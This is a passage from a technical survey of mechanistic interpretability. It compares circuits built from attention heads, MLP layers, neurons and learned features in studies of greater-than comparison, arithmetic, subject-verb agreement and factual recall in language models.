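### Do transcoder features describe the comparison better?

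Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), returned to the task with transcoders in place of the MLP layers. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

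The first factor depends on the prompt, but the second is fixed once the transcoders are trained. When a contribution passes through a head, the calculation also includes the head's attention weight and its value and output matrices. Researchers can use the fixed part to find which tokens would activate a feature without choosing a prompt.

On a first prompt, this method traced the answer to features in MLP 10 that receive their input through head 9.1, which agrees with the earlier circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues then ran 100 sentences that differed only in the last two digits of the start year, and examined the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. The strongest inputs to these features came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The three most variable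 MLP 10 features respond to particular ranges of start years, and they raise the model's scores for later years and lower its scores for earlier ones.

They also compared features with neurons in circuits of equal size. They ranked each kind of unit by how much its activation varied over the 100 sentences, kept the top k and set the rest of MLP 10 to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved more of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop, apparently because it raises all years about equally. Without that feature, a handful of features recovered most of the performance, and matching them took many more neurons.

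The comparison may favor the transcoder over the neurons. A neuron's activation can vary a lot while its output column has little effect on the years, so useless neurons could rank near the top by variance. Hanna, Liu and Variengien ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, which would have made a stronger baseline. Dropping the 24th feature after seeing the damage it did also favors the transcoder.

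Neurons have a clear advantage when many units are kept, because all 3,072 together restore the layer exactly, whereas the transcoder never recovered the model's full performance. A short list of transcoder features is easier to read, but it describes only an approximation of the layer.

Both analyses support the explanation that many units each handle part of the range of years and their outputs add up to a comparison. This agreement matters more than the number of units each method needs, because it shows that the explanation does not depend on one particular choice of node.

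### Does an automatic search find the same layers?

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider and colleagues provide a further check with a search that could remove whole layers, heads or neurons. The table compares the circuit they found in GPT-2 small with the larger hand-built circuit.

| Layer | Heads, hand-built | MLP, hand-built | Heads, search | MLP neurons, search |
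|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Included | 3 | 895 |
| 1 | 0 | Included | 0 | 569 |
| 2 | 0 | Included | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Included | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | – | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | Included | 2 | 382 |
| 9 | 1 | Included | 1 | 481 |
| 10 | 0 | Included | 0 | 619 |
| 11 | 0 | Included | 0 | 420 |

The two circuits agree much more closely than the hand-built and automatic circuits for IOI did. Both have MLPs at the start and in the last four layers, with heads mainly in the middle layers. The search kept nine heads (6%) and 3,366 MLP neurons (9%), with the largest group of neurons in the first layer. The published layer map gives only the number of heads, so the two circuits could still contain different heads.

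Layers 2 to 5 are completely inactive in the circuit the search found. Haider and colleagues take this to mean that early information about the numbers passes directly to the late layers. But a removed layer still supplies its corrupted activation, so the result shows only that the circuit can work without the information these layers add about the start year.

Their measure is also less strict than the probability difference. It ignores years within ten of the start year, so a circuit could score well without getting the exact cutoff right. Their circuit answered 99.2% of test sentences correctly on this measure. In the earlier version of the paper, it matched the full model's predictions more closely than Edge Pruning's circuit did, but in this revised version it matches them less closely (a divergence of 0.048 against 0.044).

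The larger GPT-2 XL shows a similar order. The search kept eight MLP layers between layers 0 and 9, four attention layers between 23 and 28, and every MLP layer from 30 to 45. Haider and colleagues read the four attention layers as a sign that the computation is highly localized. But the search kept all 25 heads in each of these layers. It may have failed to remove heads that do nothing, so this circuit is better evidence about layers than about individual heads.

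### Where do larger models do arithmetic?

Arithmetic combines two numbers from the prompt, while greater-than needs only one. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) studied questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", mainly in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. They used activation patching on the output of each MLP layer and each attention layer at every token. Because they also treated each attention layer as one node, their graph did not have the usual imbalance between single heads and whole MLP layers.

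Patching in activations from a question with different numbers had the largest effect on the first MLP at the positions of the two numbers and, at the last token, on attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This order suggests that attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt, where MLPs turn them into a result.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues compared pairs of questions that had different answers with pairs that had different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A part of the model that carries the original numbers should matter for both kinds of pairs, but a part that carries the result should matter only when the answers differ, because in the example above the patch would replace 32 with 32.

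The next table shows the share of all MLPs' combined effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from MLPs at the last token in the second half of the model. Goat is a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic.

| Model | Different answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |

The late MLPs lost most of their share of the total MLP effect when the answer stayed the same, while the attention layers with the largest effects hardly changed. This is good evidence that the MLPs write the result and that attention carries the numbers. The pattern is also fairly specific to arithmetic. In GPT-J, the late MLPs' share was only 8.7% when the model had to repeat a number from the prompt and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. These shares do not compare MLPs with attention.

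Stolfo and colleagues also report a neuron-level test, but they use "neurons" to mean the entries of an MLP layer's output, not its hidden units. In layer 19, the 400 entries most important for arithmetic with digits overlapped by 50% with the 400 most important for arithmetic with number words. The overlap between arithmetic and factual recall was no greater than chance. The layer evidently contributes to different tasks in different ways, but this test cannot identify the hidden neurons that do the calculation.

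### What is inside the arithmetic MLPs?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) built a component-level circuit and then split its late MLPs into neurons. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B and report similar results for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts were bare arithmetic expressions such as "226 − 68 =", which Llama3-8B's tokenizer splits into four tokens.

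At the component level, MLP layers affected the answer more than heads did. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one number or from the operator to the last position. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A linear classifier could read the right answer at the last position only after about layer 15. The circuit contains no heads in those later layers, which leaves the MLPs as the source of the answer.

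They then patched each neuron in the late MLPs separately. In each of the 16 layers, keeping 200 neurons (about 1.5%) and replacing the others with their mean activations was enough for high faithfulness. They left the early MLPs in the circuit whole. Their faithfulness score compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so it doesn't measure accuracy. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and the highest logit is 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the model would give a wrong answer.

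To find out what the neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots show simple patterns, which the researchers call heuristics. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to the range of one operand or to a remainder, such as whether the first number is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic.

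No single heuristic determines the answer. For 226 − 68, many neurons each slightly raise the logit of 158, along with the logits of other numbers that fit the same neuron's pattern. The right answer gets the highest logit because it fits more of these patterns, or fits them more strongly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

The paper reports two ablation experiments that test the idea. The first experiment set all neurons of one heuristic to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. The second experiment removed neurons chosen separately for each problem, according to the heuristics the problem fits. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not fit the problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy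 close to zero at every stage of training tested.

The second experiment is better evidence because the neurons were chosen using the numbers in the problem and the correct result. If the labels only described the plots, they should not predict so well which neurons a particular problem needs. The labels still depend on patterns that people thought to look for, and a neuron counts as a match if its strongest activations overlap enough with the expected problems. The heuristics also only partly explain the model's errors. Problems that Llama3-8B gets wrong match more heuristic neurons than those it gets right, but together those neurons promote the correct answer slightly less strongly.

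### What did the whole-layer nodes hide?

The neuron results and the component-level circuit agree on where the calculation happens but differ on whether the four operations share a mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues' component-level circuit covers all four, but about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are important for that operation alone. The paper therefore treats the neuron-level circuit as four separate circuits. A graph with whole-layer nodes cannot show this difference because it contains the same late MLPs for 226 + 68 and 226 − 68.

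Such a graph also can't show whether a layer does one calculation or combines hundreds of partial ones. "The late MLPs compute the result" is true in either case, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model has learned something like the method taught in school. In greater-than too, MLP 10 as a whole compares years, but none of its neurons does so individually.

Treating each MLP layer as one node may even have helped researchers notice the MLPs, since the node combines the small effects of its neurons. In a graph of single heads and single neurons, the few heads that move the numbers might have ranked above every neuron, and attention could have appeared to do the arithmetic.

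### Is addition a bag of heuristics or an ordered procedure?

Nikankin and colleagues measured each neuron's effect on the answer but did not trace how the neurons affect one another, so their account leaves open whether the heuristics work in parallel or in sequence. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for sequential steps in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to the outputs of all later MLPs. They built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", holding the model's attention patterns fixed.

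The graph contains several parallel paths. One handles the last digits. Its features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which supports features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with different degrees of precision, and one of them leads to features for sums near 92. The paths converge on features for sums ending in 95 and on the answer itself.

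Ameisen and colleagues call the features for combinations such as 6 and 9 "lookup table" features, and they give a mathematical reason why the model needs a step of this kind. Suppose a feature fires when u(x) + v(y) + c is positive, where u depends on the first number, v on the second, and c is a constant. A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, so

u(1) + v(4) + c > 0 and u(2) + v(3) + c > 0.

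The two left-hand sides have the same total as the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of these last two values must therefore be positive, so the feature would also fire on a sum of 4 or 6. This means a feature that receives only the two separate numbers cannot detect a particular sum however it is reached. To do so, it needs input from earlier features that have already combined the numbers.

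Interventions mostly supported the order of steps in the graph. The researchers reversed the sign of the features for a last digit of 6, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero. The features for 6 plus 9 and for sums ending in 5 or 95 became weaker, while those for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. The same change to the features for 9 gave 91, but this reading would predict 92, so the labels do not fully explain the model's behavior.

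Ameisen and colleagues say their results broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, and their features do resemble the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, since both include units for ranges and for remainders. But the graph also shows that the features for the sum depend on earlier features that combine the digits, an ordering that the word "bag" doesn't convey. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different models and different units, features in one and neurons in the other.

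The evidence for this order is narrower than the evidence for the heuristics. The graph describes one addition problem, and researchers grouped and labeled its features by hand. A cross-layer feature can represent computation that the real model spreads over several MLPs, so the graph and the model may have different numbers of steps. Researchers could test the order directly by ablating neurons in Llama3-8B that respond to combinations of digits and checking whether the later neurons for particular results stop firing.

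## What do neuron and feature circuits show for subject-verb agreement?

An English verb has to match its subject in number, so "the secretary near the cars" takes "has" and "the secretaries near the cars" takes "have". To choose the verb, a language model must detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information past the words in between, and raise the logit of the matching form. Only attention can carry the information from one word to another. But the verb does not appear in the prompt, so an attention head cannot copy the answer as it can in indirect object identification.

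Researchers have analyzed subject-verb agreement with attention heads, neurons and learned features as nodes. Most of the finer-grained work uses four sentence types that *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) adapted from earlier data. Each prompt is paired with another that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Type | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
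| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

In the first two types, the subject is the last word of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to move information about it from an earlier position. In the other two, the subject comes several words earlier.

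### What do heads and neurons each contribute?

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, began by studying whole layers and single heads in Google's Gemma 2B. In their test sentences, a relative clause follows the subject, and the model must choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have". They patched activations between prompts with singular and plural subjects. In early layers, the subject's position mattered most. Attention in layer 13 then moved the information to the last position, where the MLPs acted on it. Among the heads at that position, head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect. One head in layer 17 also helped, and another worked against the right answer.

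They also measured how much each part adds directly to the logit difference. The MLPs in layers 13 to 16 supplied most of this direct effect, with layer 13 supplying the most. The circuit therefore seems to depend mainly on MLPs by this measure, but mainly on a head by the other. These results are compatible because much of the head's effect reaches the logits through the MLPs that read its output.

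A single neuron, 2069, accounts for most of what the layer-13 MLP contributes. Gemma's MLPs are gated, so each hidden activation is the product of two values and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. When neuron 2069 is positive, it raises "are" and "were", and when it is negative, it raises "is", "has" and "was". Ferrando and Costa-jussà multiplied the output of head 7 by the neuron's input weights and found that the product was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. The head supplies the subject's number, and the neuron converts it into a preference for a verb form.

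The Spanish results were very similar, with the same main head and the same important neuron. The head's output separates singular from plural along one direction in the residual stream. Adding the direction found in English made the model choose plural verbs for singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The MLP in layer 17 contributed more in Spanish than in English, partly through neurons that do not respond to English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb choice only for plural subjects.

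This account assigns specific roles to both attention and MLP layers, but it does not explain how the early layers compute the subject's grammatical number at the subject's position, before the attention head reads it.

### What did the feature circuits contain?

Feature circuits cover more of this process. Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. Whatever it failed to reconstruct became an extra "error" node, so the graph still reproduced the original model's computation. They estimated the effect of patching every node and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold.

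Averaged over the four sentence types, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the behavior, while doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds. The paper's 2025 published version also covers Gemma 2 2B. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the paper's agreement circuits have fewer than 250 nodes in both models.

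The circuit that Marks and colleagues describe in most detail handles agreement across a relative clause. It has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behavior. Some features detect the number of the main subject, and later ones promote matching verb forms. One pathway consists of MLP features and features of the input embedding. A second starts the same way but also uses features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and attention moves the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit for agreement across prepositional phrases shares over 85% of its features with this one.

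Marks and colleagues group the nodes by function and do not give totals for attention, MLP and residual-stream features. Such totals would not reliably show each type's importance. On average, their attention autoencoders had between 127 and 215 features active at a time, depending on the layer, while their MLP autoencoders had between 5 and 160. Attention could therefore contribute more nodes to a circuit because its autoencoders divide an activation into more pieces. Residual-stream features, like those that Li and Subramani used, belong to neither type of layer. Removing the residual-stream error nodes damaged the circuits severely, while removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm, as expected, because every signal between layers passes through the residual stream.

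The faithfulness scores also cannot show how many early MLP or attention features the model needs, because Marks and colleagues ablated nodes only from layer 2 onward. They left earlier layers intact because components there tend to handle particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the training sentences.

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream, not for the hidden units between an MLP's nonlinearity and its output matrix. Their result of 1,500 neurons against 100 features therefore provides little evidence about those hidden units.

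### Why did hidden neurons give much smaller circuits than MLP outputs?

Arora and colleagues tested those units on the same benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta. For each sentence type, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find circuits and 40 other pairs to test them. They scored every node with integrated gradients, averaged the scores over the 300 pairs, and took the k nodes with the highest scores. They repeated this for many values of k and for several kinds of node: hidden MLP neurons; entries of the MLP output, the attention output, and the residual stream; and SAE features for each of those last three. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes.

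The tests measured faithfulness and completeness. Completeness, as they define it, reverses the faithfulness test, and differs from the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for indirect object identification. It is

(m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where C̄ is the model with the circuit's own nodes ablated and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for faithfulness. A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, since nothing of the behavior should remain without it.

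Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries with similar scores, even though each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons and only 4,096 output entries.

The difference arises because a change in one hidden neuron slightly changes nearly all 4,096 entries of the MLP's output. Suppose a neuron adds 4 points to the logit difference, spread evenly over the entries. Keeping that neuron as a node preserves all 4 points, while a graph of output entries would need 2,048 nodes to preserve 2 points. Real effects are less even but still spread over many entries.

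Arora and colleagues explain the result with Elhage and colleagues' idea of a privileged basis. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, so mixing the neurons before applying it would change the model's behavior. Nothing comparable singles out the entries of the MLP output. One could rotate the residual stream's axes, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and have essentially the same model with different numbers in every entry. The attribution scores fit this explanation. Scores for hidden neurons had a wider spread and more outliers, so the top few accounted for more of the total.

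Circuits of hidden neurons were also close in size to circuits of SAE features. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, and using an autoencoder with about four times as many features made little difference for Gemma 2 2B. Much of the apparent advantage of features over neurons on this benchmark came from choosing the wrong neurons.

### How does RelP work?

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by scoring nodes with RelP, short for relevance patching. This method computes its gradient on a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the prompt. In the copy, three quantities keep the values they had on that prompt and count as constants:

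- the number by which each normalization layer divides the residual stream
- the attention weights of each head
- the factor σ(x) in the MLP's nonlinear function, which multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1

After these changes, the only nonlinear step left is a multiplication inside the gated MLP. A hidden neuron's activation is h = s·p·q, where s is the fixed factor and p and q are two weighted sums of the stream's entries. Suppose s is 0.5, p is 4 and q is 3, so h is 6. Multiplying each sum by its gradient gives 6 for p and 6 for q, for a total of 12, twice the real activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this multiplication. Without the correction, the credit assigned to earlier parts of the model would double every time a path went through an MLP.

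RelP then computes a first-order score for each node, using the gradient from the simplified copy. In these experiments, integrated gradients needed ten backward passes instead of one, and averaging over so few points can also make them imprecise.

With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also improved circuits made of MLP output entries and those made of residual-stream entries. It slightly improved circuits made of SAE features for MLP outputs, but not those made of SAE features for the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues found circuits using only the original sentence from each pair, circuits made of hidden neurons again needed the fewest nodes.

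Because the search holds the attention weights constant, a neuron's score doesn't include its effect on where heads attend, and the search could miss neurons that have only this effect. The circuits still did well in the final tests, which run on the original model, where attention can change. The templates may partly explain this, since they put the subject in the same position in every sentence of a given type. The average activations that replace the neurons outside the circuit may therefore be enough to direct the heads to the subject.

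Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues still needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. The neurons themselves were easier to interpret. In a 500-node circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase, many neurons at the subject and the preposition are in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the strongest neurons are in the final layers and relate more to verb forms and pronouns. The circuit includes neurons for both stages but has no node for the attention that connects them.

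### Does a small neuron circuit mean that attention matters less?

The connection is missing because of how Arora and colleagues tested their circuits. They set the nodes outside the circuit to their average activations and let the rest of the model compute as usual. When the nodes are hidden MLP neurons, only the other hidden MLP neurons are set to their averages, and every attention head keeps running because the attention layers aren't part of the graph. Wang and colleagues' test of the head-level circuit for indirect object identification had the opposite gap, since they ablated the other heads and left every MLP running.

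In these tests, the model must need attention when words separate the subject from the verb, so the 200 neurons could not produce the behavior alone. A faithfulness near 1 shows that these neurons can substitute for all the MLP neurons when attention is intact.

The scores for different node types are not on a common scale either, because the baseline ∅ in the faithfulness formula changes with the node type. The table gives an invented example in which the full model has a logit difference of 4.

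| Type of node | All nodes of this type ablated | Circuit kept, others of this type ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Attention nodes | 0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Both circuits score 0.9, although ablating attention lowers the model's performance by 4 points and ablating the MLPs lowers it by only 1. Swapping those two drops would not change either score. The curves show how few nodes of one type can replace all the nodes of that type, not whether attention matters more than the MLPs.

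Comparing the sizes of the circuits does not solve the problem, because Arora and colleagues split attention into output entries rather than heads. These entries have the same disadvantage as MLP output entries. In Gemma 2B, the main agreement head writes the subject's number along a single direction, but such a direction generally has a component in most entries of the residual stream, so a graph of entries would need many nodes to represent what one head does. Arora and colleagues report that the highest attention scores were concentrated in a few layers, which would make sense if a few heads carried most of the signal.

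Their main curves also average over all four sentence types. In two of these, the subject is the last word, so attention doesn't need to move information about it from an earlier position. A separate comparison for the two longer types would be more informative about attention, although each curve would still have its own baseline.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) later studied the same Llama model in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that often have high scores together. One group of nine neurons in nine layers helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Their most detailed example is a related rule, that a word after "an" should begin with a vowel sound. They used KL divergence to measure how much each ablation changed the model's predictions.

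| Ablation in six MLP layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the group's six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all neurons except four that are important on most kinds of prompt | 3.15 |
| Remove all neurons except those four and the group's six | 0.053 |

The six neurons are sufficient only within those six layers, since attention and the other 26 MLP layers still run. Shilov and colleagues also require that removing the layers' neurons substantially changes the prediction, a condition that is not part of the normalized faithfulness score. Otherwise a group could pass because the layers were not needed. By these standards, groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. This low coverage fits Li and Subramani's finding that most neurons that score highly on one prompt do not recur across a task.

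In the first two rows of the table, removing six neurons did more damage than removing almost everything in their layers. This suggests that some of the other neurons promote different words, so their effects partly cancel those of the six when a researcher ablates whole-layer nodes.

### What does a circuit with both kinds of node add?

Yao and colleagues included both attention heads and hidden MLP neurons in their circuit. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with eight heads and 8,192 hidden MLP neurons each, on sentences such as "The key to the cabinet". Their final circuit has one head and 18 neurons. The head is again head 7 of layer 13, by coincidence. Ten neurons are at the subject, in layers before the head, and mostly detect plurals. The other eight are at the last position, in the two layers after the head. Some of these promote the right verb form and others oppose it,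 so if a layer containing both kinds were treated as one node, their scores would partly cancel.

They tested the circuit with two measures. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when the circuit's activations are replaced with their averages. Sufficiency is the effect of swapping in only the circuit's activations from the partner sentence, as a share of the effect of changing the subject itself. The model's preference, measured as a difference in log probability, is originally 3.48. Averaging the circuit's activations lowers it to 0.76, a fall of 78%. Swapping them lowers it to −2.29, while changing the subject lowers it to −3.48, so the swap produces 83% of the full change.

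| Nodes | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| The head and all neurons in the MLPs they considered | 83% | 88% |

The 18 neurons are about one in 6,000 of those considered. The circuit also worked on real sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. But Yao and colleagues chose it partly by hand. They do not regard it as complete, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number. They left out the first MLP layer because ablating it damages the model generally, but they suspect that this layer constructs the number that the circuit then moves.

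These measures put heads and neurons on one scale, unlike the separate curves for each type. The head's 67% effect and the neurons' 11% effect overlap, as attribution scores for successive layers do, so they can't be read as separate shares of the behavior. Yao and colleagues also tested sets of subject neurons without ablating or swapping the head directly. Early in training, about 21 such neurons were enough for at least 50% necessity and sufficiency, and a set containing 18 of them reached the same level at the end of training. That 50% and the head's 67% add up to more than 100% because the head and the neurons are successive steps in the same process.

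## Which parts recall a fact: heads, MLP layers or single neurons?

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must have stored the connection in its weights during training, because the answer can't be copied or worked out from the prompt. Researchers have looked for such facts in whole layers, single heads, learned features and single neurons. In early work, they attributed recall mostly to MLPs but could not identify which neurons were involved.

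### What did causal tracing measure?

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced 1,000 facts through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise in place of a second prompt. They ran each prompt normally, then ran it again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here, "The Space Needle"). The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then kept the noise but restored some activations to their clean values, and measured how much the probability rose.

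| Restored outputs | Token | Average rise at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | Last token of the subject | 6.6 points |
| Attention layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Attention layers | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 points |

The MLP effect peaked around layer 17 and the later attention effect around layer 32. Meng and colleagues emphasized the MLPs because such a strong effect so early, at the end of the subject, was unexpected. The largest rise in the table came from attention, so the table does not show that MLPs matter more overall.

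Each of these figures is for ten consecutive layers, which Meng and colleagues restored together because restoring one layer's output had almost no effect. In GPT-2 XL, ten layers contain 64,000 MLP neurons and 250 attention heads. Comparing ten full layers of each type avoids the usual imbalance between single heads and whole MLP layers, but it is far too coarse to identify a single head or neuron.

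A window can also have an effect that none of its layers has alone. If a researcher restores one MLP layer, the later MLPs at that token still read a partly corrupted stream and add corrupted outputs. Restoring the whole window replaces those outputs too. Suppose five MLP layers each add one unit of a signal, and a later head can retrieve the city only if the signal reaches three units. Restoring any one layer has no effect, but restoring all five fully recovers the answer.

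In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching a window of adjacent MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Patching one layer at a time produced only a weak peak. A strong effect from a window is therefore evidence about the group of layers, and a circuit diagram that showed it as one important MLP node would be misleading.

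The peak also depends on how the subject is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject for a similar one, as in their Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, the peak near layer 16 almost disappeared. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in training, though they do not dismiss the noise results as illusory. Another possible reason is that noise also removes information the two landmarks share, which a swap preserves.

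Meng and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on windows of restored outputs. They restored the residual stream at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring states from the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states from higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention instead produced no such pattern. The early states evidently help only because later MLPs process them. They concluded that middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

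They also changed facts by editing a single MLP layer, which seemed to support this conclusion. Later work weakened the argument. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), as cited by Geva, Bastings and colleagues in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), found that edits can also succeed where tracing does not locate the fact. A successful edit shows that a layer can supply a new answer, but the model may have kept the old one elsewhere.

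### How do MLPs and attention share the work?

Geva and colleagues studied how a model retrieves a particular fact about a subject, using about 1,200 facts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which state the relation ("is owned by", for example), lowered it by 35% to 45%. The effect of blocking the relation words peaked in earlier layers, so the relation apparently reaches the last token before the subject does.

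Geva and colleagues then examined what the subject's last token contains before attention moves information out of it. At each layer, they converted the residual stream to logits, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured what share appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero cut it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%. They call this process enrichment, because the MLPs add many facts about the subject before the model selects one.

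Attention layers extract the answer more often than MLP layers do. A layer counts as extracting the answer if the top token in its update to the last position matches the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of facts, and at least one MLP layer did for 31.3%. Before attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so attention does more than copy whatever ranks highest there.

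Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, a head's value and output matrices mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These mappings came from 150 of the model's 1,200 heads. The calculation is approximate because it gives the heads raw token embeddings instead of the enriched subject representations they normally receive. Still, it is evidence against the idea that MLPs store facts and attention only moves them.

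The extraction counts may understate the MLPs. A layer that raises "Seattle" by 3 points and "Portland" by 4 does not count, even if another layer has already lowered "Portland" and the 3 points decide the answer. The counts are also per layer, so they do not show whether one head or 20 produced an extraction.

### Is the division of labor the same in every model family?

The two stages are common, but the role of early attention varies. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching and, in every language model tested, found important early layers at the subject and important middle and late layers at the last token. At both positions, these included attention and MLP layers.

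In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts per model. Restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token had the largest effect in GPT models and most Llama models. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention also had a large effect, often larger than the MLPs' effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that the Qwen-based models recall facts mainly through early attention.

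Their freezing test gave a different result. They restored the residual stream, as Meng and colleagues had, and froze the attention or MLP layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention frozen | MLPs frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

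By this test, the Qwen-based models depend on MLPs about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues think the test fails to suppress attention, because information can take other routes around a frozen attention layer. They give more weight to a third experiment, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. In the smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models, removing early attention sharply reduced the number of related words the models could produce.

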